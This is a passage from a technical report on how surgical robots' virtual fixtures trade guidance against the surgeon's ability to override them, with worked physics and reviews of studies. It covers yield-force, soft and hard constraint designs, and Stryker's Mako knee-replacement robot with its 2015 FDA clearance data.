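Participants in the Hopkins experiments had instructions to leave the path and could see the circle, so they did not have to discover that the guidance was wrong. A surgeon with a misplaced fixture has to notice the problem and decide that the robot is mistaken before pushing against it. Because the experiments measured only the push, they provide some evidence about whether an override is physically easy to carry out, but not about whether surgeons would use it at the right moments.

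van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, came closer to this question, though not in surgery. They studied people who operated a remote arm with guidance based on an inaccurate model of the surroundings. One might expect people to cope better with bad guidance if they can feel more clearly what the tool is touching. The researchers found no evidence that better force feedback helped people detect the inaccuracies or deal with them. If the same is true of surgeons, improving the sense of touch at the console will not be enough to make an override useful.

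We also can't determine from the Hopkins results how often overriding a fixture would help or harm a patient. Participants traced a printed curve, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing as tissue does, and the published accounts do not describe them as surgeons. A wrong movement only reduced their accuracy, so they had little reason to hesitate before leaving the path. A surgeon near an artery might hesitate for longer than the movement itself takes. The task was abstract partly because the project was not limited to surgery. KTH's *Human Machine Collaborative Systems* lists cell manipulation and the assembly of microscopic devices among its applications, alongside microsurgery.

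### Whether later experiments confirmed the trade-off

Later studies support the claim that guidance improves accuracy on the path, and some used tasks closer to surgery. Becker, MacLachlan and colleagues tested a handheld instrument on artificial eyes in *Vision-Based Control of a Handheld Surgical Micromanipulator with Virtual Fixtures* (2013). When people traced veins and peeled membranes, virtual fixtures significantly reduced positioning error and the force on the tissue. In tracing tasks, the fixtures also did significantly better than software that only cancels tremor.

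The evidence in *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) is weaker. In a pilot study with ten people, a fixture learned from a few demonstrated points improved accuracy in a cutting task. In an analysis that left out one of the test objects, the effect on the length of the cut was significant at the 5% level, but the effect on its offset was significant only at the 10% level.

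There is less evidence on how guidance hinders users who leave the path, partly because, as Van Oosterhout and colleagues explain, most research on haptic guidance generates the forces from an error-free model, so participants have no need to resist. *Optimal Action-based or User Prediction-based Haptic Guidance* (2021) surveys earlier work, and the results it reports fit the Hopkins findings. Most of the studies it covers found that guidance improved performance and comfort and reduced workload. But when the user and the guidance disagreed, users sometimes pushed harder for a while or performed worse, and excessive interference demanded more physical effort and made the system feel less comfortable and controllable. Marayong and colleagues judged performance by time and error alone, so their experiments did not measure this added effort.

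*Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies* reports that guidance that was off by 7.5 mm still gave better results than no guidance. The work was for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose operators will have to handle radioactive parts from a distance. A 7.5 mm error may be tolerable when handling reactor parts, but it would be very large next to an artery, so the finding doesn't show how much error a surgeon could tolerate.

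None of these later studies repeated the Hopkins off-path tasks. Studies with several devices and more realistic tasks now support the finding that guidance improves accuracy. For surgical robots, however, the evidence on how much guidance hinders users who leave the path still comes largely from eight people tested with a sine curve.

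## Control designs that yield, hold firm or hand over

On the Steady-Hand Robot, a fixed admittance ratio slowed every departure from the path by the same factor, whether the user had slipped or meant to leave it. Engineers have since tried other ways to handle conflicts between the surgeon's movements and the robot's corrections. Some fixtures hold until the surgeon pushes hard enough, some give way a little to every command, and some never give way. In another design, the surgeon selects how much control the robot has instead of pushing against it.

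### A wall that yields to a hard push

*A Control Framework to Generate Nonenergy-Storing Virtual Fixtures* (Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto, 2008) describes a fixture that behaves like a heavy box on a rough floor. The box moves only when the push is stronger than the friction, and it stays where it is when the pushing stops. Engineers call this behaviour plasticity, and the force at which movement starts is the yield force.

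Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto let the user through the fixture for a reason close to the ethical case for an override. In an earlier conference paper, *Passive Virtual Fixtures Based on Simulated Position-Dependent Anisotropic Plasticity* (2007), they wrote that a computer-generated fixture "is not fully reliable", so the operator must be allowed to enter the forbidden region.

The tool stays on the boundary until the force applied to it exceeds the yield force, then moves into the region against a constant resistance equal to the yield force. The resistance is much lower on the way back out. On the smaller of the two devices in the 2008 experiments, the yield force was 3 newtons and the resistance on the way out was 0.5 newtons.

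With an admittance ratio above zero, even a gentle sideways push causes some movement, so slow, unintended drift can still occur. The yield-force fixture allows no movement under a gentle push, so the user can find the boundary by pressing lightly.

A yield-force fixture resists movement but hardly ever produces any, so it also avoids the unwanted movements of spring-like barriers, which can jerk the tool when the surgeon relaxes their grip. *A Shared Control Approach to Robot-Assisted Cataract Surgery Training for Novice Surgeons* (2025) lists safe release among its design requirements, meaning that letting go of the input device must never cause a dangerous movement. However, if the tool slips into the protected region, a yield-force fixture leaves it there until the surgeon notices and withdraws it.

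The weakness of this design as an override is that it responds to force, and careful people push gently. Suppose the yield force is 5 newtons. A surgeon who decides to cross the boundary near an artery may push slowly and steadily with 4 newtons, and the tool will not move however long the push lasts. Now suppose the surgeon's hand jerks and pushes with 8 newtons for a twentieth of a second. On a device that simulates a 2 kg tool, like the larger one in the 2008 experiments, the tool would move as follows:

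- Acceleration during the jerk: (8 − 5) ÷ 2 = 1.5 m/s²
- Speed at the end of the jerk: 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 m/s
- Distance covered during the jerk: ½ × 1.5 × 0.05² = 1.9 mm
- Distance covered before the 5 newtons of resistance stop the tool: 0.075² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 1.1 mm

The slip carries the tool 3 mm into the region, further than the 2 mm margin around the artery in the earlier example. The deliberate push doesn't advance the tool. To override the fixture, the careful surgeon has to push harder than may feel safe next to an artery, and keep pushing that hard to go deeper.

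A higher threshold stops more slips but makes a deliberate override rougher. The right value also depends on the task, because a surgeon who needs 6 newtons to cut tough tissue could push through a 5-newton wall without meaning to.

Kikuuwe and colleagues tested the fixture with one experimenter on a small desktop arm and on a heavy geared arm with a yield force of 20 newtons. On both arms, the experimenter could push through the wall only by exceeding the threshold. But on the heavy arm, fast impacts carried the tool's simulated position a few millimetres past the boundary.

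The cause was momentum. Stopping a mass M that moves at speed v within one control cycle of length T takes a force of Mv/T, and the wall cannot supply more than its yield force R. It therefore catches the tool cleanly only if the speed is below

v = RT / M = 20 N × 0.001 s ÷ 2 kg = 10 mm/s

The desktop arm works on a different principle. Its corresponding limit is about 1.2 metres per second, and the experimenter saw no overshoot there.

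To fix this, Kikuuwe and colleagues made the software hold the tool on the boundary for a few control cycles after contact. Five cycles, or 5 milliseconds, worked on a flat wall, and they used 15 cycles on a curved one. A longer hold might also filter out slips, since a jerk lasting a twentieth of a second would end before the wall gave way. But they expect a hold of more than a second to feel unnatural, because the resistance would suddenly disappear after a wait. They left choosing the hold time and yield force to later experiments with users.

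### A fixture with adjustable softness

*SoftNash* (Inui and Ryu, 2025) presents a fixture designed to avoid "fighting" the user. The fixture yields to every command to some extent, with no threshold, and a single number, τ (tau), sets how much it yields.

The name comes from game theory. Inui and Ryu model the person and the robot as two players, each with a cost to minimise. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its cost by changing only its own action. The robot's cost rises with the tracking error and its own effort. Inui and Ryu add a term, weighted by τ, that rises as the robot's action departs from the user's command.

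The effect is easiest to see in one dimension. Let c be the correction the robot would make if it ignored the user's command, h the user's command, and u what the robot actually does. With the other quantities set to 1, the controller minimises

(u − c)² + τ(u − h)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (u − c) + τ(u − h) = 0, and therefore

u = c / (1 + τ) + τh / (1 + τ)

As τ increases, the weight on the correction falls as 1/(1+τ) and the weight on the user's command grows as τ/(1+τ). Suppose the fixture's correction is 3 newtons towards the path and the user's command amounts to 3 newtons away from it. At τ = 0, the robot applies the full 3 newtons towards the path. At τ = 1, the two cancel out. At τ = 2, the robot applies 1 newton away from the path, so the fixture helps the user leave it. On a real device, the weights also depend on the machine's dynamics and other settings, so these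 fractions are only approximate.

Inui and Ryu tested the design on twelve volunteers in a non-surgical task. The volunteers used a desktop haptic device to follow a target moving through three-dimensional space for 60 seconds in each of eight modes. In the table below, conflict is the energy the device spent pushing against the hand's movement, and sense of agency is a questionnaire score for how much in control people felt.

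| Mode | Tracking error | Conflict | Workload (0–100) | Sense of agency (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | About 9 mm | 0.053 J | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| τ = 0 | About 9 mm | 0.040 J | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| τ = 1 | About 9 mm | 0.020 J | 32.5 | 3.68 |
| τ = 2 | About 9 mm | 0.012 J | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| τ = 3 | About 9 mm | 0.017 J | 35.4 | 5.28 |
| τ = 5 | About 11 mm | 0.014 J or less | 44.7 | 5.66 |
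| τ = 8 | About 14 mm | 0.014 J or less | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| No assistance | About 15 mm | 0 J | 65.0 | 6.37 |

At τ = 2, people were about as accurate as with the conventional fixture. Conflict fell by 77% and workload by 39%, and the sense of agency more than doubled. If this carries over to surgery, a designer could make a guidance fixture much less tiring to use with little loss of accuracy. With twelve people, though, the study could have missed a small drop in accuracy.

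These results are weaker evidence about overrides than they appear, because the fixture always guided people to the right place. They show how comfortable people found a soft fixture that was correct, but nobody had a reason to leave the path, so the study didn't test whether people could escape a fixture that was wrong. The conflict measure also counts any force against the hand's movement, including useful force that slows a hand about to overshoot.

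The sense of agency is also a doubtful design target, because a surgeon can feel fully in control of a tool that is going to the wrong place. People felt the most agency without any assistance, when they also made the largest errors and found the work hardest.

The benefit of a fixture fades gradually as it gets softer, and at τ = 8 the fixture was barely better than none. Around an artery it would fail sooner, because τ gives accidental movements the same weight as deliberate ones. Inui and Ryu kept τ fixed during each trial and suggest that future versions adapt it to the user and the task. That would help with differences between people and procedures, but the software would still need to tell which of a surgeon's movements were deliberate.

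### Constraints that no command can break

Other engineers build fixtures that the surgeon cannot push through. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) describes constraints that keep a tool out of a restricted region "even if this contradicts the commands given to the robot".

One controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the joint velocities that bring the tool closest to what the surgeon commanded while satisfying a set of inequalities. The boundary is included in these inequalities. A stronger command changes the goal but cannot remove an inequality, so the surgeon cannot move the tool past the boundary by pushing harder.

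For a forbidden region, the inequality is

ḋ ≥ −ηd

where d is the distance to the boundary, ḋ is how fast that distance is changing, and η is a gain the engineer chooses. The tool may approach no faster than η times the remaining distance. If η is 2 per second, the limit is 20 mm/s at a distance of 10 mm, 2 mm/s at 1 mm, and zero at the boundary. If the surgeon keeps commanding the fastest possible approach from a starting distance d<sub>0</sub>, the distance after time t is

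d(t) = d<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−ηt</sup>

so the tool gets ever closer without arriving. Movement along the boundary or away from it remains free. Marinho and colleagues contrast this with an earlier design that lowered the robot's response near an obstacle and so hindered movement along the obstacle too.

The case for having no override appears in a follow-up, *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (2018). The paper concerns operations through the nose and deep in the brain, where surgeons use instruments 100 to 300 mm long in a space 20 to 30 mm across. The endoscope or microscope shows the area around the tips, but the instruments can collide anywhere along their shafts.

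Marinho and colleagues argue that the usual ways of warning the surgeon work poorly here. A collision halfway along a shaft affects the tip in complex ways, so it is hard to convey as a meaningful force on the surgeon's hand. A visual warning can also mislead. Some of these robots have more joints than the task requires, so the same tip movement can be safe in one arm posture and cause a collision in another, and the surgeon controls the tip but not the posture. They conclude that it is safer and simpler for the robot to avoid such collisions by itself.

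This argument fits the 2019 ethical account better than it may seem. The strongest reason for an override is that the surgeon may see something the robot has not detected, but here the surgeon can't see the shaft. The correction also may not oppose the surgeon's intention, since a robot with spare joints can often move the shaft aside while the tip goes where the surgeon wants. The argument does not justify a hard boundary at the tip, because the tip is in the middle of the surgeon's view.

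The 2018 paper tested the method in simulations of two robotic arms. In the follow-up, Marinho and colleagues used two physical robotic arms. In one experiment, the robot traced a path inside a 3D-printed head model. In another, an operator used the system to cut a flexible membrane. They report that the method prevented the arms from colliding with each other and with their surroundings.

The guarantee applies to the distance in the controller's model, so it doesn't help if poor registration has put the boundary in the wrong place. Someone then has to change the model or switch the constraint off.

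### Splitting the directions between surgeon and robot

A hard fixture can still leave the surgeon in charge of part of the movement. *Virtual fixtures with autonomous error compensation for human–robot cooperative tasks* (Castillo-Cruces and Wahrburg, 2009) describes a design that gives the surgeon complete control along the preferred directions, while the robot corrects any deviation across them. A surgeon drilling along a planned line, for example, would decide how far and how fast to drill, and the robot would keep the drill on the line.

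Castillo-Cruces and Wahrburg also describe a manual version. The system still defines the path and the direction of the correction, but the tool moves only if the surgeon applies force. In the autonomous version, the robot makes the sideways correction by itself.

The autonomous version is attractive because it divides responsibility clearly. The surgeon is responsible for how deep the drill goes, and the robot for keeping it on the line. But this doesn't settle who is responsible for the line itself. A surgeon who sees that the line is wrong can stop advancing the drill, but can't override the robot to steer it in the right direction.

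### A handheld robot that gives up guidance before safety

A controller can give safety priority over guidance. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2026) treats the safety fixture as a set of inequality constraints and includes the guidance in the objective. When the robot cannot satisfy both, the controller reduces the guidance to maintain the safety fixture.

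With a handheld robot like the one Becker and colleagues tested on artificial eyes, the operator holds the whole device, and small actuators move the tip relative to the handle. The robot has nothing to brace against, so it can't push back on the hand and can only move the tip to compensate for the hand's motion. The 2013 control framework could enforce only one fixture at a time, so enforcing a safety fixture meant switching off the guidance.

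Ho and colleagues asked four novices to hold a needle tip on a target for five and a half minutes under a microscope. The needle was 0.61 mm thick and passed through a hole 1.32 mm wide, which represented the opening where an instrument enters the eye. The novices were supposed to keep the shaft from touching the edge of the hole. The hole was outside the microscope's view, so they had to infer contact from how the tip moved. Each novice did two trials in each condition.

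| Condition | Share of time touching the edge | Longest contact | Average tip error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 38.7% | 95 s | 0.36 mm |
| Tremor filter only | 72.0% | 217 s | 0.47 mm |
| Safety fixture only | 0.2% | 0.9 s | 1.11 mm |
| Safety fixture and guidance | 0.3% | 0.4 s | 0.38 mm |

Without help, the novices touched the edge for more than a third of the time, once for over a minute and a half. They evidently could not be relied on to notice the contact, which supports the argument for firm constraints outside the surgeon's view. They did worse with the tremor filter, which smoothed the hand's movement without taking account of the hole. Ho and colleagues suggest that the filter's delay may have disturbed the cues the novices had learned to use.

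The safety fixture alone tripled the tip error, because the robot kept the shaft clear by moving the tip off the target. Adding guidance brought the error back to roughly what it was without the robot.

The way the guidance fades also tells the operator something. Let s be the share of the actuators' range that the robot would need to provide both full guidance and safety. The fraction of guidance it provides is

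α = (0.85 − s) / (0.85 − 0.50)

with α limited to values between 0 and 1. Up to half the range, the operator gets full guidance. At 0.78, the highest value in the trials, the operator got 20%. Guidance was below full strength 79% of the time, and people spent much more time just above the halfway mark than just below it. Ho and colleagues think they were using the loss of guidance as a cue to reposition their hands.

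The robot can move the tip only within a space about 4 mm wide and 4 mm high. An operator who moves the handle far enough can exhaust that range, and then neither fixture can hold. This limit acts as an unintended override, which a large slip would trigger as easily as a deliberate movement. Safety also depends on the software's prediction of the next hand movement, with a 0.2 mm margin for error.

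The order of priority seems sensible for surgical robots in general, since a guidance fixture loses less of its value by giving way than a forbidden region does. But the experiment doesn't show what should happen if the safety fixture is in the wrong place, because the hole was a real object whose position the team had measured.

### Handing control over gradually

*Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robotic Systems*, by Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a system that lets the surgeon change how much the robot does during a task. The system covers levels 0 to 2 of the autonomy scale and uses one virtual fixture for all three.

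The fixture is a tube around the planned path. At level 1, the surgeon moves the instrument freely inside the tube and feels a spring-like force when the instrument leaves it. The surgeon also chooses the tube's radius, and a wider tube guides less closely but leaves more room for fine adjustments. At level 2, the radius shrinks to zero and a constant force draws the instrument along the path. At level 0, the tube widens as needed so that the instrument never reaches the wall.

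The surgeon transfers control by selecting a level, and generally has to acknowledge every change, whether it gives the robot more control or less. The software then adjusts the fixture to the chosen level and the current stage of the task. When the surgeon takes over from level 2, the driving force drops to zero and the robot stops advancing. The tube then gradually widens to the radius the surgeon has chosen, which allows sideways movement without a sudden lurch of the instrument.

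The surgeon can also influence the robot by hand without changing the level. At level 2, a simulated point with mass M and damping D moves along the path according to

Ma + Dv = f<sub>c</sub> + f<sub>a</sub>

where a and v are its acceleration and speed, f<sub>c</sub> is the constant driving force, and f<sub>a</sub> is the part of the force from the surgeon's hand that acts along the path. Hagmann and colleagues used a driving force of 2 newtons. If the surgeon holds the handle back with 2 newtons, the two forces cancel and the robot stops. A push along the path speeds it up. A sideways push works against the spring and doesn't change the planned path.

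The surgeon can therefore slow or stop the robot with a hand on the controls, but must change the level to move the instrument somewhere else. If a robot at level 2 is sewing in the wrong place, the natural reaction is to pull the handle sideways, but this gives only limited help until the surgeon selects level 1 or 0.

Hagmann and colleagues first tested the design with a simulated arm. In one test, a virtual wall blocked the arm as it moved by itself, and the arm slowed and stopped where the wall's resistance balanced the driving force. In another, the arm moved smoothly when the level changed between 1 and 2. A user then used real arms to move a ring between pegs, switching levels on the way, and to place a row of stitches in a training pad at level 2. The user controlled the opening and closing of the gripper throughout.

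These tests show that the transfers work mechanically, but not how long a surgeon needs to notice a mistake, select another level and regain full freedom of movement. That time matters most for an override under time pressure. Hagmann and colleagues planned a study with clinicians.

### Telling a slip from a decision

The table shows that the designs respond very differently to the same two pushes. One is a steady 4 newtons for a second, and the other is the jerk of 8 newtons for a twentieth of a second. In both cases the tool starts at the edge of a protected region. The first row uses the gain of 2 mm/s per newton from the Hopkins example.

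| Design | Steady push | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Admittance ratio of 0.3 | Enters by 2.4 mm | Enters by 0.24 mm |
| Yield force of 5 newtons | Does not enter | Enters by about 3 mm |
| Adjustable softness | Meets resistance that depends on τ | Meets resistance that depends on τ |
| Hard constraint | Does not enter | Does not enter |

The oldest design separates the two pushes best on this test because it responds to both the strength and the duration of a push. But it lets slow drift through, and it responds the same way to a deliberate push and a long lapse of attention.

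A button or pedal could avoid the problem by letting the surgeon signal an override separately from pushing against the boundary. A surgeon whose hand slips is unlikely to press a pedal at the same moment, so the boundary could stay hard until the surgeon releases it on purpose. The drawback is an extra action, which takes time and which the surgeon may get wrong under stress.

Hagmann and colleagues mention several such triggers in their review of earlier work. In one suturing system, predefined gestures move the robot from one step to the next without changing its level of autonomy. In another, the user presses a button to switch the robot from assisting to acting by itself, but cannot use the button to switch it back. Surgeons need a way to take back control at least as much, because doing so is usually more urgent than handing it over.

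Another system in the review divides authority between the operator and the robot automatically. Such a robot could in principle detect that the surgeon intends to cross a boundary and give way without a pedal or a hard push. But the surgeon's power to overrule the robot would then depend on the robot's estimate of the surgeon's intent. If the software misclassified a deliberate movement as a slip, it would block the surgeon when the override was needed, so the design would still need a trigger that doesn't rely on the estimate.

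## Mako: a bone-cutting robot with enforced boundaries

Stryker's Mako, a robot for knee and hip replacement, has a command that unlocks its boundary, so surgeons don't have to push through it. The command also switches off the saw, so they can move the tool freely but can't cut with it.

Stryker's manuals describe the robot that hospitals use. Patents from its subsidiary Mako Surgical explain the design in more detail, but the numbers in them are the inventors' examples and may differ from the settings of the robots Stryker sells.

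### From scan to cut

Suppose a patient with a worn, bow-legged knee needs a total knee replacement. The surgeon will saw off the worn surfaces of the femur (thigh bone) and tibia (shin bone) and fit an implant over the cut ends.

Planning starts with a CT scan, which the software turns into a three-dimensional model of the bones. In Stryker's *Mako TKA Surgical Guide* (2016), a Mako Product Specialist, who helps run the software, marks landmarks on the scan and the surgeon reviews them. The surgeon then places a virtual implant on the model. For a bow-legged knee and Stryker's Triathlon implant, the default plan straightens the leg and removes 6 mm of bone from the less worn outer side of the femur and 7 mm from the outer side of the tibia. The surgeon can change these values. If the plan would cut a notch into the front of the femur, the software displays a warning.

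In *What is "haptics" and why does it matter with Mako?*, Westrich, a knee surgeon and paid consultant to Stryker, explains that the software also ties the boundaries to the position of the virtual implant. If a surgeon plans the implant 1 mm deeper, the boundary therefore moves 1 mm deeper.

In the operating room, the surgeon pins reflective markers to each bone, and a camera follows them. The surgeon then collects points on the bone surface for the registration. Before cutting, the surgeon can still adjust the plan to suit the tightness of the ligaments.

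For each cut, the surgeon brings the robotic arm close to the knee and presses a trigger. The arm's motors line up the saw with the planned cut, about 20 mm from the bone. In what Stryker calls Cutting Mode, the saw then has power, and the surgeon moves it through the bone by hand while the arm keeps it within the boundary. According to a later Stryker description of the procedure, the surgeon can double-click the trigger to move on to the next cut.

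The surgeon feels the boundary as resistance, and the system also gives visual and audible feedback. A monitor shows the tool on an image of the bone, and the software updates the display as either moves.

### Flat boundaries and volumes

In total knee replacement, the boundaries are thin and flat. The surgeon can slide the saw within the permitted zone, but the blade must stay parallel to the planned cut. Westrich notes that Stryker based these boundaries on the Triathlon femoral cutting block, the metal guide for the same implant.

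In partial knee replacement, the boundary usually encloses a volume. The surgeon uses a burr, a small rotating cutter, to hollow out a shape that fits the implant. The burr can go anywhere inside the volume but not beyond it.

The type of boundary depends as much on the cutting tool as on the operation. Stryker's *Bone Preparation with AccuStop* lists two ways of preparing a partial knee. The surgeon can make every cut with the burr, or cut the back of the femur and the top of the tibia with a saw and the rest with the burr.

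Both kinds of boundary keep the tool inside a permitted zone, whereas the boundary in the first section's artery example surrounded the structure to avoid. Mako's boundary marks where bone should be removed, so it doesn't protect a ligament inside that zone.

The boundary is still more dependable than it would be in soft tissue, because bone is rigid and the camera can follow its movements.

### When the surgeon pushes against the boundary

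Moses, Quaid and Kang (2007), in *Method and Apparatus for Controlling a Haptic Device*, describe a spring-like barrier of the kind explained in the first section. In their example, the stiffness is 20 newtons per millimetre. When the force reaches 22.5 newtons, the software reports a fault and disables the tool. The tool is then

22.5 ÷ 20 = 1.125 mm

past the boundary.

The barrier acts like a spring, so pressing harder can still move the tool further, but the saw stops after about a millimetre. Stryker's *Mako Total Knee Clinical summary* confirms that the marketed robot has an automatic switch-off option designed to keep the saw from cutting outside the planned area.

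Stopping the saw when it crosses the boundary is a sensible way to deal with slips. A surgeon whose hand jerks can cut only slightly too far, and a stationary blade does much less damage than a moving one. But the saw also stops if the surgeon crosses the boundary on purpose.

### When the bone moves or the camera loses sight of it

If the leg shifts a little, the software moves the boundary with the bone, but the boundary can lag behind. Moses and colleagues give an update rate of 15 to 30 times a second for the camera and 2,000 for the arm. At 15 updates a second, a bone moving at 26 mm/s travels about 1.7 mm (26 ÷ 15) between updates. The inventors add filters and corrections for the delay, but note that poor tracking can still leave small pits and ridges in the cut surface.

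In their example, the software reports a fault if the tibia moves faster than 26 mm/s or the femur faster than 40 mm/s. It then disables the saw and the boundary, because if the leg slipped off the operating table, an active boundary would follow it and drag the robot's arm down too.

Stryker's guide describes a similar feature, the Velocity Limit, in the marketed robot. If the markers on a bone move too fast, the saw loses power, a warning sounds, and the boundary stays off until the leg is steady.

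The camera can also lose sight of the markers, for instance when somebody blocks its view. In the patent, the software then disables the saw and warns the surgeon. If the tool isn't touching the boundary, the arm becomes free to move. If the surgeon is pressing against the boundary, it stays in place for about a second, because removing it suddenly could make the surgeon's hand lurch forward. If the markers are still hidden after that, the boundary disappears.

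Stryker's *Mako System User Guide* warns that if the camera moves while the arm is inside the boundary, the arm may move out of the incision.

| Event | Saw | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Tool goes about 1.1 mm past the boundary (patent) | Off | Stays on |
| Bone moves too fast (patent and guide) | Off | Off |
| Camera loses the markers (patent) | Off | Off, after about a second if the surgeon is pressing against it |
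| Surgeon unlocks the boundary (guide) | Off | Off |

### How the surgeon can leave the boundary

Stryker calls the unlocked state Free Mode. If someone selects it during cutting, the system disables power to the handpiece before it disables the boundary. The surgeon can then move the arm out of the way or withdraw the saw. A function called Stereotactic Recovery restores the boundary afterwards. *Systems and methods for haptic control of a surgical tool* (Otto, Iorgulescu and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that checks several conditions before it reactivates the boundary.

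Free Mode overrides the robot's control over movement, since the arm keeps working and follows the surgeon's hand. But it doesn't let the surgeon make the cut that the boundary was blocking. Things switch off in a deliberate order that prevents a running saw from coming loose while the surgeon is leaning on it.

The patent by Moses and colleagues also includes a fuller override, but only for bringing the tool to the knee. The robot can guide the tool along a planned path, and the surgeon can turn this guidance off to steer around a retractor or lamp that the camera doesn't track. The inventors prefer to keep the tool's power off during this stage. They were evidently more willing to let the surgeon overrule the robot when the blade wasn't moving.

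A surgeon who wants to cut somewhere else with the robot's help has to change the plan. For example, to take another 2 mm off the tibia, the surgeon moves the virtual implant 2 mm deeper, and the boundary then allows the cut. Otto and colleagues also describe an offset to the boundary that the surgeon can adjust before or during the procedure. Changing the plan takes longer than pressing a pedal, but bone cutting rarely demands a split-second decision, and the surgeon can usually stop the saw to think.

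However, someone else may have to make the change. Stryker designed the software for the Mako Product Specialist to operate from a separate workstation under the surgeon's direction. A surgeon who relies on the specialist has to explain the problem and wait for the change.

### The button marked Override

Mako has an Override button, but the user guide describes it as a way to use the cutting handpiece freehand if the robotic arm fails. Someone must first press the emergency stop, which locks the arm's joints, and then lift a cover and press the button. The surgeon controls the handpiece with a foot pedal.

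The surgeon can then cut without any boundary. Because the robot no longer holds or guides the saw, this is closer to switching the robot off and keeping one of its tools than to an override in the strict sense. The foot pedal is optional equipment, so a team that hasn't connected it may not be able to use the handpiece this way at short notice.

The surgeon can also finish the operation with ordinary saws and metal cutting blocks, provided that the hospital has them ready.

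It is hard to find out exactly when Mako intervenes. Stryker's guide defines the Velocity Limit by "excessive velocity" but gives no number. Mako Surgical's summary for its 2015 FDA clearance, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, lists tests of registration, cutting accuracy and how well the robot keeps to the boundary. It reports each result as "Pass" without giving the required or measured accuracy. The patent's figure of 1.125 mm is only an example, so it doesn't tell a surgeon how far the saw can go before it stops.

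### An illustration: a registration error of 3 mm

Suppose the registration places the model of the tibia 3 mm lower than the real bone. The surgeon planned to remove 7 mm from the outer side, but the boundary is 3 mm too low, so the robot permits a cut of 10 mm. The saw meets no unusual resistance, and the monitor shows it where it should be.

If the error goes the other way, the boundary stops the saw at 4 mm. A surgeon who sees that too much bone remains and tries to cut deeper feels the robot push back. With the patent's figures, the saw would stop 1.1 mm past the boundary, short of the extra 3 mm needed.

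An error towards the back of the knee could be more dangerous, because the saw could travel 3 mm too far towards the ligament and blood vessels there.

The robot's resistance, sounds and monitor image would not reveal such an error, because they all depend on the same registration. Stryker's checkpoints would probably miss it too. The surgeon inserts a small metal marker into each bone and can later check its position, but this only shows whether the tracking markers have shifted since the registration. If the registration was wrong from the start and nothing has moved, the check can still pass.

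The surgeon needs evidence that doesn't come from the robot's calculation. The surgeon can touch a recognisable point on the bone with a tracked probe and see whether the monitor shows the probe in the same place, or hold a conventional cutting guide against the bone before sawing.

The surgeon can also measure the first piece of bone with a caliper, allowing for the bone that the blade turned to dust. If it is 10 mm thick instead of 7 mm, the registration may be wrong. This check comes too late to correct the first cut, but it can prevent the same error in the next one.

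After finding the error, the surgeon would do better to repeat the registration than to unlock the boundary or shift the plan by 3 mm. Shifting the plan might correct this cut but leave others wrong, especially if the model is also tilted.

### The study behind the 2015 clearance

The FDA cleared Mako for total knee replacement in August 2015, under the reference K143752. The clearance summary describes a clinical study that enrolled 100 patients at three US sites. Surgeons implanted 89 knees with the robot and followed the patients for three months. The study had no control group, and Mako Surgical instead compared the complications with published rates for manual surgery.

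| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Complications in the main safety measure | 0 of 89 patients |
| Average deviation from the planned leg alignment | 1.53° and 1.56°, according to two reviewers |
| Alignment more than 10° off the leg's mechanical axis | 0 patients |
| Score for pain, stiffness and function | Improved by 29.6 points on average |
| Adverse events of any kind | 33, in 32 patients |
| Events related to the system or procedure | 1 (a saw tooth left in the knee) |
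| Events possibly related to the device | 3 (another saw tooth, and two cases of swelling and pain) |
| Serious events judged unrelated | 9 (8 manipulations of a stiff knee under anaesthesia and 1 blood clot in the lung) |

The alignment result is good evidence that surgeons could carry out their plans with the robot. The reviewers used X-rays taken after the operation, which don't depend on the robot's registration, and left out two patients because of problems with the images. However, measuring alignment would not reveal the error in the illustration, because moving the whole boundary 3 mm down without tilting it changes the depth of the cut but not its angle.

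The zero in the first row excludes the two patients who needed a second operation to remove a saw tooth from the knee (2 of 89, or 2.2%). These operations didn't count towards the main safety measure, which covered only a selected list of rare complications. The summary doesn't explain why the teeth broke off, and a boundary may have no effect on that kind of failure.

Eighty-nine patients are also too few to rule out uncommon complications. If a complication affects one patient in 50, the chance of seeing none in 89 patients is

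0.98<sup>89</sup> ≈ 0.17

or about one in six.

The study's summary doesn't report how often surgeons unlocked the boundary or finished by hand, or why. Eleven of the 100 enrolled patients did not receive an implant with the robot. Some of their surgeons may have switched to manual instruments, or the patients may have left the study before surgery. The summary doesn't give the reasons, so these cases don't establish a rate of conversion to manual surgery.

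The FDA requires manufacturers to file adverse-event reports, which can reveal failures that a study of this size misses. But calculating a rate from these reports also requires knowing how many operations took place. The reports may also omit cases where an override worked, because there may be nothing to report if a surgeon unlocks a faulty boundary in time to prevent harm to the patient.

The robot has changed since 2015 but works on the same basic principle. Innolitics' *Mako Total Knee Application* (2026) reproduces the FDA documents for a February 2026 clearance that added a new implant part. The clearance involved no new clinical data, and the summary still describes an arm that "passively" constrains the surgeon's preparation of the bone.

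### Stryker's comparisons with manual surgery

Stryker, which manufactures Mako, claims that the robot makes knee replacement more accurate and protects soft tissue better than manual surgery. In its clinical summary, Stryker cites studies that support these claims, but it has a commercial interest in which studies it includes.

In a non-randomised study of 58 robotic and 52 manual operations, scans after surgery showed that the tibial part of the implant was closer to plan with the robot. The median error in its slope was 1.1° with the robot and 2.7° without. But the average error in the overall alignment of the leg did not differ significantly, at 2.2° with the robot and 2.4° without.

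Stryker also cites a study by Sire and colleagues in which 99 of 105 measurements of cutting depth (94%) were within 1 mm of the plan. This seems to address the depth error in the illustration, but the data came from Mako's own software. If the software measured the cuts using the same registration that guided them, the measurements could match the plan even if the registration was wrong.

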